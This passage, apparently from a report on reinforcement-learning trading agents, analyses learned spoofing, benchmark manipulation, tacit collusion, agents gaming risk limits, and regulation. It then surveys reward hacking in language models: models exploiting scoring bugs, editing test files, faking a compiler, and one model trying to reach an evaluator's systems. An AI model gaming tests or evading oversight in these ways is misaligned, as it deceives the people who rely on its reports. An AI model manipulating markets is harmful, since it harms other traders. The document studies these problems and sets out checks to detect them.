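Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, gave their agent no manipulative action. It is a market maker that can place small or large limit orders, place market orders or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus α times the square of its inventory, and its state is its inventory and the balance of the order book. If V_b is the number of shares in the best bid and V_a the number in the best ask, the balance is

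(V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

The book is buy-heavy if the balance is above ⅓ and sell-heavy if it is below −⅓. If each side has 200 shares, adding a bid for 600 raises the balance from 0 to 0.6. Spoofing in this model is a large order on one side followed by an order on the other.

Their figures for Cisco shares on Nasdaq in April 2023 show why the sequence is profitable. An offer to sell at the best price had a 6.7% chance of trading within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and a 17.7% chance in a buy-heavy one. Suppose the book is sell-heavy and the agent wants to sell shares it holds. If the book stays as it is, two honest attempts of five seconds each give the agent a 13% chance of selling one. If it instead spends the first five seconds on a large bid that tips the book, its one attempt to sell has a 17.7% chance. However, there is also an 18.5% chance that someone sells to it first, which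 leaves it with more shares than before.

An agent with a weaker inventory penalty will therefore spoof more. Cartea and colleagues prove that if fill rates follow this pattern, the best policy includes spoofing for some range of α, and they find such a range for every stock they examined. So a developer who weakens an inventory penalty to raise profits may also make spoofing worthwhile.

The researchers built the market's reaction into the model. In the main version, a large order always shifts the balance of the order book, and at most one unit of it can trade. The one-unit limit rules out the kind of accident that probably caused the large losses of Byrd's agent. The result also concerns the optimal policy, so it applies to an agent that has learned well enough to find it. The researchers' definition of spoofing is also broad. In the case they examined for Amazon shares, the sequence was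 optimal only when the agent would have benefited if its large order had traded, so it is hard to say that the agent intended to cancel that order.

### A market with trend-followers

In Mizuta (2020), *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, the market's reaction to the AI trader comes from 900 simulated traders, whose orders depend partly on the stock's underlying value and partly on recent price trends. At each of 800 moments, the AI trader can only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that also recombines candidates, searches for the best list of 800 actions over 15 million simulations.

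Following the winning list, the AI trader bought heavily early on. The trend-followers bought because the price was rising, and it kept climbing after the AI trader had nearly stopped buying. The AI trader then sold at the higher price. These were real trades, so the strategy is closer to the impact-based manipulation of the previous section than to spoofing. The simulation valued any shares left at the end at their underlying value, so the trader could not gain by inflating the final price.

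When Mizuta repeated the search with fixed prices, as in a backtest, the manipulation disappeared. The best list mostly bought shares priced below their value at the end.

The search discovered the manipulation but did not learn a policy, because the list is the same whatever the market does. All candidates also traded against the same 900 traders with the same random numbers, so the winner could exploit details of that one history. Mizuta ran the full search only once. He argues, fairly, that one success is enough to show that the danger exists, but we can't infer from it how readily an agent would manipulate a market it had not seen before.

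### Losing on the trades, winning on the benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published price or rate that other contracts use to calculate payments. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a trader who owns such contracts and also trades in the market that determines the benchmark. It tests simple handwritten strategies and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. When the trader manipulated the benchmark, it did worse on its trades but more than made up for this on its contracts, at the expense of whoever held the other side of them.

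For example, if an agent gains 1,000 dollars for each cent the benchmark rises, it can lose 3,000 dollars on trades that push the benchmark up by 5 cents and still end 2,000 dollars ahead. Someone checking only its trading account would see the loss and conclude that it trades badly.

The researchers gave the agent contracts tied to the benchmark, which created the same incentive as in the closing-price trade, and left it to learn the trades. An earlier version, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, reported the same pattern of gains and losses using only simple handwritten strategies, so learning was not essential to the outcome.

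### Two traders who hold back

In all these cases, one trader exploits the others. Several learning agents in the same market can also end up exploiting everyone else together, without any single agent's orders looking unusual.

Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 24 dollars more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by 1 dollar. If each buys 8 shares, the price rises by 16 dollars, which leaves a profit of 8 dollars a share, or 64 dollars each. Neither can do better by changing only its own order. If each buys 6 shares, the price rises by 12 dollars and each earns 72 dollars, but either could then earn more by buying 9 while the other still buys 6.

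| A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |
| 9 | 6 | 81 | 54 |

The row with 8 shares each is the competitive outcome, and the row with 6 each is what a cartel would choose. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked which of these two outcomes learning agents would reach.

In each period of the simulated market, two informed traders trade a new short-lived asset whose true value they know. Noise traders trade at random, and some other investors buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after observing total orders. Each informed trader is a separate Q-learning agent, rewarded only with its own profit. Its state is the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The agents cannot communicate or observe each other's orders.

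The agents reliably earned more than the competitive profit. With little noise trading and many price-sensitive investors, they captured on average about 75% of the difference between the competitive profit and the cartel's. In the example above, that would mean a profit of 70 dollars instead of 64. Dou and colleagues report a gain of about 10% in their market. The other traders were worse off, with a less liquid market and prices that reflected less information.

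### Retaliation and bad luck

The researchers found that the agents reach this result in two different ways, depending on how noisy the market is.

When there is little noise, the agents learn to retaliate. Each agent can roughly infer how much the other traded from the previous price, because larger orders move the price further. To test for retaliation, the researchers added an unexpected order that moved the price against the trained agents. After a tiny shock, the agents didn't change how they traded. After larger shocks, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount whatever the size of the shock, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that.

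Retaliation makes holding back worthwhile. In the example, an agent that buys 9 shares instead of 6 gains 9 dollars once. If two periods of competition follow, it loses 8 dollars in each, for a total of 14.8 dollars after discounting at the paper's factor of 0.95.

The agents reach this pattern without planning to punish each other. Early in training, both act mostly at random, and aggressive trading is most profitable. It becomes less profitable as both adopt it. Through occasional experiments, the agents then learn that holding back after a moderate price move brings more reward. When both hold back, the next price move is also moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large move, aggressive trading still works best.

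Giving the agents a longer history of prices and values strengthened the collusion. This richer state also helps each agent respond to its rival.

When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal too little for retaliation to work, but the agents still hold back because their learning is biased against aggressive strategies. Suppose an aggressive strategy is worth 10 on average and a cautious one is worth 9. In this study, Q-learning moved the estimate of a strategy's value 1% of the way towards each new result. If random trades cause a loss of 1,000, the estimate for the aggressive strategy falls from 10 to −0.1, so the agent switches to the cautious one and rarely tries the aggressive one again to correct the estimate. A lucky gain of 1,000 raises the estimate to 19.9, but the agent then keeps using the strategy, and the estimate drifts back to 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect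 than good luck, and aggressive strategies are more exposed to both. Dou and colleagues call the retaliation "artificial intelligence" and this bias "artificial stupidity".

More noise in the market weakens collusion through retaliation but strengthens collusion through biased learning. Making the agents care more about future profits strengthens collusion through retaliation and hardly affects collusion through biased learning.

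### Is it collusion?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their own abstract. They instead define collusion by behaviour. The agents must earn more than the competitive profit, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense.

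Brown's objection is stronger against the biased learners, because they have no arrangement of any kind. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not count this as collusion. Agents that respond to a rival's aggression with aggression of their own are closer to a tacit cartel. In both cases, though, the objection is about what to call the extra profit, and the name doesn't change how much the other traders lose.

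It is harder to say how likely this is outside a simulation. Yang (2025), discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describes the paper as a study of what the algorithms do once learning has stabilised, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period a second, that is about 230 days to 1,600 years.

Dou and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that firms train their agents in simulators, which can run through many trading periods quickly. But their agents learned to collude by training against each other, and rival firms do not normally share a simulator. Cartea and colleagues found that when two market makers learned to spoof separately, offline, their strategies sometimes clashed, depending on their starting inventories. When they learned together online, they coordinated, for example by taking advantage of each other's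 spoof orders. Collusion is therefore a greater risk if agents keep learning after deployment, or if several firms buy agents that one supplier trained together.

### Why an MDP with one agent hides collusion

Agent B is part of agent A's environment. B's orders affect the next price, so A's transition probabilities depend on B's policy. While B is learning, those probabilities keep changing, which breaks the assumption of stationarity. Once B's policy stops changing, A faces an ordinary MDP in which large orders tend to be followed by worse prices. The best policy in that environment is to trade cautiously, and the model does not distinguish B's retaliation from any other feature of the market.

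A's MDP also leaves out the competitive profit. Knowing that 72 dollars is too much requires knowing that both agents would earn 64 if they competed, which depends on both agents' behaviour. A's developer sees only an agent that makes good money with modest orders. A backtest would not help, since recorded prices do not react to A's orders and so cannot show how the other agent would retaliate.

A biased learner earns 72 against a rival who buys 6 shares, when it could earn 81, so a careful test of that agent alone would reveal a training failure. Its developer has a strong reason to fix this. If both developers do so, and neither agent learns to retaliate, both agents go back to earning 64. Better training can therefore undo this form of collusion, whereas agents that retaliate have already found policies that neither can easily improve on alone.

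As with manipulation, whether this behaviour is reward hacking depends on whether the owner would give up the extra profit to avoid it. Even an owner who would has trouble writing that preference into the reward. Byrd's spoofing detector needs only one trader's last 20 actions, but whether buying 6 shares is collusive depends on what the rival would do if the order were 9. A's developer therefore cannot calculate a penalty for collusion without a model of the rival.

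## Setting limits and checking the trained agent

A developer who cannot write a wish into the reward can still limit what the agent may do and check what it does after training. Both methods have weaknesses, and some limits change how an agent takes risk without reducing the damage it can do.

### Limits and penalties

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and limits the expected total cost. The developer wants the policy π that

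maximises J_reward(π), subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit. The cost could be the size of the agent's position, or 1 for each day on which it breaks a rule. The usual way to solve the problem uses its Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_reward(π) − λ × (J_cost(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising the reward minus an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost. But the training program also adjusts λ, raising it while the agent's cost is above d and lowering it (never below zero) while the cost is under d.

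Suppose an owner wants an agent to hold at most 100 shares. Out of every 100 days, holding 200 would earn an extra 20 dollars on 90 days, 80 dollars on nine days and 400 dollars on one day. The agent can tell these days apart.

| Rule | Days over the limit | Extra profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,920 |
| Fixed penalty of 50 dollars a day | 10 | 1,120 |
| Constrained MDP allowing one day in 100 | 1 | 400 |
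| Block on any order that would exceed 100 shares | 0 | 0 |

The fixed penalty deters breaches on ordinary days, but on ten days a breach earns more than the penalty. If the best opportunities come in turbulent markets, those are probably the days the owner was worried about. The constrained MDP raises λ to between 80 and 400 dollars, so a breach is worthwhile only on the best day. Preventing every breach would require λ to exceed 400 dollars, and even then the agent might break the limit if a breach could earn 1,000 dollars on some day of live trading. The block would still work on that day, because it does not depend on what a breach would earn.

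An agent can also satisfy a limit on an average while often exceeding it. The firm described earlier wanted average exposure of at most 10 million dollars and preferred a moderate policy (exposure 8, profit 6) to a cautious one (0 and 5) and a bold one (12 and 9). An agent that picks the bold policy five times in six, and the cautious one otherwise, has an average exposure of exactly 10 and an average profit of 8.3. It satisfies the constraint, even though exposure exceeds 10 million in five episodes out of six.

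Training may not even settle on that mixture. L is highest for the bold policy when λ is below ⅓ and for the cautious policy when λ is above ⅓, so training can swing between the two. The moderate policy is never best. A developer who wants a limit to hold every day should therefore block the orders that would break it.

### Obeying a limit and losing more

Banks often limit risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a set probability of exceeding over a set period. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at 1% is a million dollars, it has a 1% chance of losing more than a million in a day, but VaR does not measure how much more it could lose.

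An agent can exploit this by selling contracts for 1 dollar each that pay the buyer 100 dollars if an event with a 0.9% chance happens. Each contract earns 10 cents on average. Because the event's probability is below 1%, the VaR shows no loss however many contracts the agent sells. If it sells 1,000 contracts on the same event, it either gains 1,000 dollars or loses 99,000.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove that a similar problem arises for an ordinary risk-averse trader who must keep the probability of finishing below some floor at or under α. Under the best plan, the trader behaves much as if there were no limit in good markets. In moderately bad markets, the trader buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly α, the trader buys no protection.

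The limit lets the trader leave a fraction α of cases uninsured, and the trader chooses the worst markets because they are the most expensive to insure against. Insuring against the intermediate cases also costs money, so the trader ends up poorer in the worst markets than with no limit.

The figures below use Basak and Shapiro's formulas, with the settings from their charts, to show the size of the effect. The trader maximises the logarithm of wealth over one year, with interest at 5% and a market Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The trader starts with 100 dollars, the floor is 90 dollars and α is 1%.

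| Final wealth (dollars) | No limit | VaR limit | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year | 114 | 102 | 101 |
| 1-in-10 bad year | 68 | 90 | 90 |
| Just inside the worst 1% | 45 | 40 | 74 |
| 1-in-1,000 bad year | 33 | 30 | 54 |

The last column shows Basak and Shapiro's alternative, which limits the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. The limit here is 1 dollar. A bigger loss uses up more of this limit, so the trader keeps some protection even in the worst markets. In the contract example, limiting the expected loss to 100 dollars would stop the agent at 112 contracts.

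In the cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulate, the VaR limit made losses in the worst markets 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit. These losses were often two to ten times those under the expected-loss limit, though for more cautious traders the two were sometimes almost equal.

The model also assumes that prices move smoothly. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps and finds that they lead the investor to choose fuller protection, which eases the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the VaR limit. A limit on expected loss depends on the same estimates, so if the developer puts the chance of the event at 0.1% instead of 0.9%, the agent can sell nine times as many contracts.

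### What restrictions cost

Removing an action is the most dependable restriction, and sometimes it eliminates only profit the owner didn't want. In the earlier closing-price example, blocking orders in the last minutes of the day cut profit from 9,000 dollars to 6,000, and the lost 3,000 had come from manipulation. Usually the restriction also reduces honest profit. Preventing an agent from placing or cancelling waiting orders stops it from spoofing, but also from working as a market maker. Saidd's currency agent also earned a lower total return after he shortened its list of actions.

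Position limits cap the damage from a mistake, but they do little to stop an agent from manipulating prices on a smaller scale. In the simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the best schedule with two trading speeds built up 3.3 units and earned 0.0010. An agent limited to holding 1 unit could still earn about half as much by buying in 19 steps and selling in two. A cap on order size works even less well. With orders of at most 0.5 units, less than half the size of the original sales, the agent could still earn more than three-quarters of the original profit.

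The developer can instead train the agent in a market model where no round trip makes money from its own impact. This also reduces profit if the model is too simple. Suppose an agent expects a share to rise by 10 cents, and the true impact cost of buying Q shares is 0.2√Q cents a share. The best order is about 1,111 shares and earns 37 dollars. A linear model that gives the right cost for 100 shares would have an impact cost of 0.02Q cents a share. An agent trained on that model would buy 250 shares and earn 17 dollars. The developer can avoid most of this loss by using the more realistic manipulation-free models described earlier, though none of them prevents spoofing.

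### Checking the trained agent

Each restriction still allows some faults, so the developer also has to examine what the agent learned. Six checks detect most of the faults described so far.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward with measures left out of training | The reward rises while the other measures fall | Misspecified reward |
| Rerun the agent with higher costs | A small increase wipes out the profit | Simulator that undercharges for trades |
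| Rerun it with stronger permanent impact | Profit grows | Price manipulation |
| Trace the profit to whoever lost it | The losers are traders who react to the agent's orders | Spoofing or similar manipulation |
| Test unseen periods | Profit disappears | Overfitting, or memory of the test period |
| Look for rare large losses | Results bunch just inside a risk limit, with a few far beyond it | Gaming of the limit |

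The agent's reward could be compared with measures left out of training, such as the largest fall from a peak, the share of orders cancelled, the prices clients received and the manipulation-proof measure. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated this kind of comparison for video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. One of their detectors tracks the correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective over 50 steps, and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. On episodes that experts had labelled, their full set of detectors caught 82% of the reward hacking, and 22% of its alarms were false.

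Checking a trading agent is harder, because those researchers could measure the true objective, such as completing a game. A trading agent's owner usually has only a few partial measures. These also lose their value if the developer uses them to choose between agents, because that selects agents that score well on them for any reason. For the same reason, a detector used to help train an agent, like Byrd's, cannot be an independent check on it.

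When testing the agent under higher trading costs and stronger market impact, the developer should keep its policy fixed, because retraining would let it adapt. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 trades that each gain 5 dollars before costs of 4 dollars, while another makes 50 trades that each gain 24 dollars before the same costs. Both earn 1,000 dollars after costs. If costs rise by a quarter, the first earns nothing and the second still earns 950 dollars.

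Raising permanent impact is a sharper test for manipulation. An honest buyer loses money when its purchases push the price up further, but a manipulator can earn more because its profit comes from pushing the price. If the permanent impact parameter θ doubles in the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the same 18 purchases and three sales earn 0.0034 instead of 0.0010. The test can also expose the closing-price trade.

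To check where the agent's profit comes from, the developer needs a simulator in which other traders react, such as Byrd's, because recorded prices don't show who lost money. The developer can then hide the agent's waiting orders from the other traders and measure how much profit remains. The accounts should include every contract whose value depends on the market, such as those tied to a benchmark. To test for collusion, the developer can force one agent to trade more aggressively for one period and watch whether its rival retaliates.

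**Unseen periods.** The backtest statistics described earlier allow for luck, but the choice of period also matters. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten of the firms it regulates. Some tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress and added new periods as they occurred. After testing, many firms began live trading with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely.

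**Rare large losses.** Past data may contain no crisis. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that a crisis occurs once in 43 years and adds that there are no data on how large trades affect liquidity. At that rate, ten years of prices have a 79% chance of including no crisis. The developer should therefore revalue the agent's holdings as if the market had fallen by 10%, 20% and 30%. In this test, an agent that sells options will show a large loss even if it has never lost money before.

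It also helps to look at what the agent does after losing money. When wealth is in danger of ending below the floor, Basak and Shapiro's trader sometimes takes much more risk than a trader without a limit would, to try to get back above the floor.

### What regulators require

Some of these checks are legal duties in Europe. The main EU rules for trading algorithms, known as RTS 6, date from 2017. Britain kept its own version, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). A firm's development and testing methods must ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test it away from live trading, and set limits on its orders and positions before deployment. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

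The word "unintended" is hard to apply to a learning agent because the firm must first know what it intended. Many firms in the 2025 review kept a written description of each algorithm's objective, which the FCA counted as good practice. But manipulation would fit a description that reads only "make a profit". The review also found that some firms thought about misconduct mainly when monitoring completed trades, and less during testing.

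Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. This quickly stops a spoofing agent, but it doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm whose agent has sold thousands of options still bears the risk on them. The rules separately require a plan for managing the remaining positions.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, deals more directly with machine learning. It lists retraining among the changes that should make a firm consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm whose agent learns continuously therefore has to decide how much drift in the agent's behaviour is too much.

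The briefing also says that traders must not be able to get round a blocked order by splitting it into smaller ones. Firms should therefore check the total size of the original order as well as each piece. A learning agent may never place an original order, because it chooses each small trade separately, so its firm needs a limit on the running total of its trades.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

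American rules focus on the orders that reach the market. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be mistakes. FINRA guidance from 2015 recommends that firms test their algorithms and be able to disable them quickly. The CFTC, which regulates futures trading, proposed detailed rules on testing in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

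### When nobody intended the manipulation

Under American futures law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intends to cancel it before it trades. The first criminal conviction under that law was Michael Coscia's, in 2015. The programmer who had built his trading software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. If an agent learns to spoof from profit alone, there is no such instruction to use as evidence. Prosecutors would have to show what the people around the agent knew, for example that they kept running it after seeing its cancelled orders.

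A rule like this gives a firm a reason not to trace the source of its agent's profit, because doing so might reveal spoofing and the firm is legally safer in one respect if it doesn't know. Duties to test and monitor remove some of that advantage by making the failure to check an offence in itself. RTS 6, for instance, requires firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation on all their trading.

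The EU and Britain also define market manipulation largely by its effect. Under their market abuse regulations, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Criminal cases still generally depend on a person's state of mind. The effect-based test suits learning agents better, but a patient buyer's honest bid can mislead other traders too. The regulations allow a defence for legitimate trades that follow accepted market practice, but this defence again depends on someone being able to explain why the agent placed the order.

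### Learning to profit from market stress

An agent can pass all these tests and still be dangerous to everyone outside the firm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that trading models might learn that market stress raises their profits and act to make it more likely. It adds that models could manipulate markets without the human manager intending or knowing about it.

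Suppose a stock trades at 97 dollars, and several indebted funds must sell it if the price falls to 95. An agent sells 1,000 shares short at an average of 96, which pushes the price down to 95. The funds' forced sales push it down to 85, and the agent buys the shares back at an average of 87, for a profit of 9,000 dollars. A market model that rules out price manipulation would not necessarily prevent this. The proofs for such models assume that other people's orders move the price by zero on average, but here the agent's own sales trigger the orders it profits from.

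The Bank's scenario was hypothetical. In April 2025, it found that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used, and in its latest survey of British financial firms, only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. Danielsson's point about data also makes the scenario somewhat less likely, because an agent trained on a history with hardly any crises has little chance to learn how to profit from one. An agent has far more opportunity to learn this if it trains in a simulator full of indebted funds or keeps learning in live markets.

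To test whether the agent makes crashes more likely, a developer could run the same simulated market many times with and without it and compare how often the market crashes. The result would depend on how much the simulated funds had borrowed and when they would have to sell. A single firm does not know these details about its competitors. Regulators can collect some of that information, and the Bank of England lists system-wide exercises on AI among the tools it may use in future.

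## Market profit compared with learned rewards

Most of the trading agents described so far learn from profit, which depends on prices that other traders help to set. Chatbot developers have no comparable measure of the quality of a summary or a piece of advice, so they often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its score as the reward. These learned rewards fail differently from profit, and some trading systems now combine the two.

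### Fitting a reward model to human preferences

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model learns to give each answer a score R, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j)/τ))

Here τ measures how noisy people's choices are. If τ is 1, people prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

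That last step tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the recorded comparisons, so the reward model learned to favour length. This does little harm while answers are of ordinary length. But a language model in training can write answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising after the quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and mention having seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

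Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They checked the optimised answers with the large model, whose score they called the gold score.

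Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The gold scores followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2, so with these constants the larger search would produce worse answers. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

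Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the comparisons help. In their model, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising K far above ln M therefore brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. Their experiments over that range fitted the formula closely, even when random noise had changed a third of the recorded preferences. For the smallest reward models, though, a formula using ln M without the square root fitted about as well.

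### Do abler agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with handwritten rewards. They built nine flawed proxies in four environments: road traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

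In one traffic task, the aim was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose 19 highway cars travel at 25 metres a second, or at 20 if they have to let one more car in. Merging gives all 20 cars an average speed of 20, while leaving one car stationary gives a higher average of 23.75, even though that driver never arrives.

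More training and finer control over actions also lowered the true reward in some tasks. In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem.

Gao and colleagues did not see the same pattern with learned rewards. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

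Since then, much of the evidence has come from programming, where the reward depends on an outcome, namely whether the code passes a set of tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes leading models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When METR asked them, the models acknowledged that users would not want this. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for different prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

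Those evaluations tested finished models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) shows the behaviour developing during training. A model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its answers. When passing the test was its only reward, the model quickly learned to exploit this access. Adding a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations nearly eliminated the cheating and improved accuracy, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

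A model can also exploit loopholes in tests without tampering with them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identified 28 tasks whose tests a language model could pass with wrong code. Across 134 published sets of results, success rates on these tasks averaged 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of equal difficulty. Repairing the tests is also hard. Language models wrote new ones, but 62% of these rejected the correct solution.

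The evidence on ability is now mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks with visible tests of each feature and hidden tests of the features working together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The researchers call the shortfall on the hidden tests reward hacking, and it was smaller for stronger models. But this measure does not separate cheating from honest failure. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. A weak model that tried and failed to make the features work together would also have a shortfall, so some of the trend may reflect skill.

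*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear link between ability and cheating in cybersecurity tests, although every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI thinks that training methods matter a great deal, and recent results fit that view. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the safety firm Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Earlier in 2026, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR estimated that it could complete tasks of 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Gray Swan and METR used different tests,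 so these figures do not measure how much OpenAI's models have improved.

A developer building a trading agent on a language model therefore can't assume that a more capable model will exploit the reward more, or that it will exploit it less.

### Point by point

| | Reward model or AI judge | Software tests | Profit from live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the reward | A model the developer chose | Code the developer chose | Other traders, through prices |
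| Typical error | Consistent bias | Cases the tests leave out | Luck, and whatever profit leaves out |
| How the agent can affect the measurement | Writing what the judge overrates | Editing the tests, if it has access | Moving prices |
| Repeating an exploit | Pays the same each time | Pays the same each time | Usually pays less |
| Change over time | Fixed until someone retrains it | Fixed until someone rewrites them | Constant |
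| Who pays for a mistake | Mostly the user | Mostly the user | The owner, and sometimes other traders |

**Noise and bias.** Random error wastes effort but does not by itself make optimisation harmful. Suppose a measured score is the true score plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that

expected true score = average + (measured score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

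For example, the true annual returns of a group of strategies might have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while luck adds a standard deviation of 15 in any one year. A strategy that beats the group's average by 30 points in one year is then, on average, only about half a point better in true return. Choosing it achieves almost nothing, but a higher measured return never predicts a lower true one. In the experiments, by contrast, the gold scores eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its errors were no longer random.

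OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a consistent bias in a real product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that did not. Random error would have favoured such answers in about half of the datasets. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

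Profit doesn't favour particular words, as a learned reward can, but it consistently mismeasures what the owner wants because it omits legal constraints and any large loss that hasn't happened yet. More market data reduces the noise but does not add these missing terms.

**Altering the measurement.** A coding agent with access to its tests can rewrite them, as in the arithmetic puzzles. In one AISI evaluation that a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A trading agent cannot normally edit its broker's records, so realised profit is harder to fake. Marked profit is easier to distort, as the closing-price trade showed.

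**Exploits that stop paying.** In the linear impact model from the previous section, a share is about to rise by 10 cents and buying Q shares has an impact cost of 0.02Q cents a share. The agent's profit, in cents, is

Q(10 − 0.02Q)

This peaks at 250 shares and returns to zero at 500. The formula has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, but in the market the agent's own reward falls after the peak, so the agent learns to stop there. With a reward model, only the gold score falls. The proxy keeps rising, so training pushes the agent past the peak.

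A replay of past prices lacks this limit, and the limit may also fail to stop price manipulation, where the agent profits from its own effect on prices.

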